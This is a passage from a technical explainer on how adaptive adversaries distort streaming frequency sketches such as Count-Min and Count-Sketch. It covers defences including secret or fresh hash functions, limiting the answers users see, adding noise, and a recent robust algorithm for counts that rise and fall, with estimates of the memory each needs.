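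Count-Keeper combines the other two designs, using Count-Min's upper limit and HeavyKeeper's lower limit on each count to improve the estimate. A large gap between the limits also suggests that something is wrong. In 100 attacks with 65,536 insertions each, Count-Keeper raised a warning every time. On ordinary data, which included shopping records and the text of *Moby-Dick*, it raised only three warnings in nearly 7.7 million estimates. These results are promising, but Markelon and colleagues didn't report testing the warning against an adversary trying to avoid it.

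Cohen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* that Count-Sketch is vulnerable too. An adversary who sees only the list of the most frequent keys, without their counts, can make the sketch omit the most frequent key. In simulations, the adversary needed about five queries per row of the sketch to create a bias as large as the sketch's normal error, and about 80 per row to make the bias four times as large. Only the last input depended on earlier answers, so watching a system's normal operation might give an adversary enough information for the attack.

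All these tests gave the adversary much more control over the data than one customer of a busy service would have.

### Secret hash functions and fewer answers

An obvious defence is to compute the hash functions with a secret key, so that outsiders can't tell which counters a request will change. According to Markelon and colleagues, Redis used fixed, public hash functions. An adversary can study those in advance without querying the system. With secret functions, the adversary has to experiment on the live system, where the operator may notice and slow the experiments down.

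But in the tests, keeping the hash functions secret reduced Count-Min's error by less than 1%, because the adversary could still ask for estimates. Secrecy protects a sketch only if the operator also limits access to its estimates. If nothing users see depends on the sketch, their requests can't depend on its hash functions, and the ordinary guarantee applies.

An operator will want to act on some of the results, and Woodruff and Zhou describe how to calculate the extra memory this requires. The operator counts every history of answers a user might see, and makes the sketch's chance of failure small enough to cover them all. Suppose an operator checks one account each day for a year with a Count-Min sketch, and each day the user sees either a restriction or nothing. There are then 2^365 possible histories. The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of rows, so the operator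 can add rows until the overall chance across all these histories is below 1%.

| Restrictions the user may see in the year | Possible histories | Rows needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 11 |
| At most 5 | About 53 billion | 36 |
| Any number | 2³⁶⁵ | 264 |

Limiting visible restrictions to five a year reduces the sketch's memory by a factor of seven. Showing customers exact estimates would require far more rows, because there would be many more possible histories.

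### Fresh hash functions

An operator can also replace the hash functions before anyone has learned much about them. But the analyst can subtract one table from another only if both use the same hash functions. Hardt and Woodruff point out that drawing a new sketch may be impossible if the old data exist only in sketched form. For example, an operator that has deleted Monday's logs can't put Monday's requests into a new table.

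The operator can solve this for consecutive windows by filling two tables each day, one with hash functions shared with the day before and one with functions shared with the day after. It compares Monday with Tuesday using the functions those days share, then discards those functions. If it reveals no results before Tuesday ends, no request in either table can depend on that comparison. This doubles the memory needed. Comparing each day with seven earlier windows would take up to 14 tables a day, because every comparison needs its own hash functions.

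Adding noise to the answers lets an operator use the same hash functions for longer. This is differential privacy applied to the sketch's random choices instead of a customer's data. The simplest way to give m safe answers is to keep m separate sketches and use each once. With noise, memory needs to grow only as √m, so 10,000 answers take roughly 100 times the memory of one, ignoring constants, instead of 10,000 times. For finding k frequent keys, Cohen and colleagues reduced the required size from about √m × k^1.5 to √m × k, which is ten times smaller when k is 100.

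The number of safe answers grows with the square of the sketch's size. *The Cost of Compression* (2025) presents attacks that need a similar number of queries against sketches that estimate the overall size of a change. For those sketches, doubling the memory therefore gives about four times as many safe answers, and reading the same counters differently can't improve much on that.

### Robust algorithms and their memory cost

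Researchers call a streaming algorithm adversarially robust if its answers stay accurate even when each new input depends on all the earlier answers. This takes fairly little memory when counts can only rise. If the algorithm rounds its answer to the nearest power of two, the answer changes only about 30 times as the total grows from one to a billion. The algorithm can keep about 30 sketches and switch to a new one each time the rounded answer changes. The adversary learns almost nothing between changes. More advanced methods need very little more memory than an ordinary sketch, according to Woodruff and Zhou.

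Changes between windows are harder to handle because they can rise and fall repeatedly. An account that is busy on alternate days changes the answer every day, so the operator would soon run out of unused sketches. Hardt and Woodruff's limit also applies here. They proved it for real-valued inputs, whereas requests are counted in whole numbers, but *Lifting Linear Sketches* (2025) extended such limits to whole-number data.

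Many researchers believed that *every* robust algorithm for counts that rise and fall would need memory proportional to the number of keys. Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, proved them wrong with an algorithm that starts new sketches while the data are still arriving. Let z be the list of changes up to some moment and q the list of later ones. The squared size of the total change is

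‖z + q‖² = ‖z‖² + 2⟨z, q⟩ + ‖q‖²,

where ‖z‖² is the sum of the squares in z, and ⟨z, q⟩ multiplies each key's earlier change by its later one and adds up the results. An old sketch can estimate the first term and a new one the last. If the later changes are unrelated to the earlier ones, the middle term is close to zero and the algorithm can ignore it.

If the middle term is large, the later changes must resemble the earlier ones or their reverse. Suppose one account rises by 3 and then falls by 3. Ignoring the middle term gives 9 + 9 = 18, but the true answer is 0. The algorithm uses the old sketch to detect the mistake, then improves its estimate of the earlier changes using the later ones. With a relative error of ε, each correction reduces the squared distance between the estimate and the actual earlier changes by a fraction of at least about ε². The algorithm therefore makes at most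 about log(n)/ε² corrections, which gives the adversary few chances to learn about the old sketch. Repeating the process over shorter and shorter stretches of data protects the new sketches too.

The memory needed grows as a power of 1/ε and log n rather than in proportion to n. The same approach can list, at every moment, all the keys whose change is at least a fraction ε of the overall size, which is very close to what an operator wants from a heavy-changer sketch. This doesn't contradict the limit on linear sketches, because the algorithm as a whole isn't linear.

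So far this is a mathematical result, and Gribelyuk and colleagues don't give the exact powers or constants. With ε at 0.1 and five million accounts, log₂(n)/ε² is about 2,200. Each sketch has to withstand a number of queries proportional to the square of that, which is about five million, roughly the number of accounts. An exact table for those accounts would take only about 80 megabytes at 16 bytes each. Its counts don't depend on random hash functions, so an adaptive adversary can't distort them. The new algorithm is more likely to be useful for prompt fragments, which can be far too numerous for an exact table.
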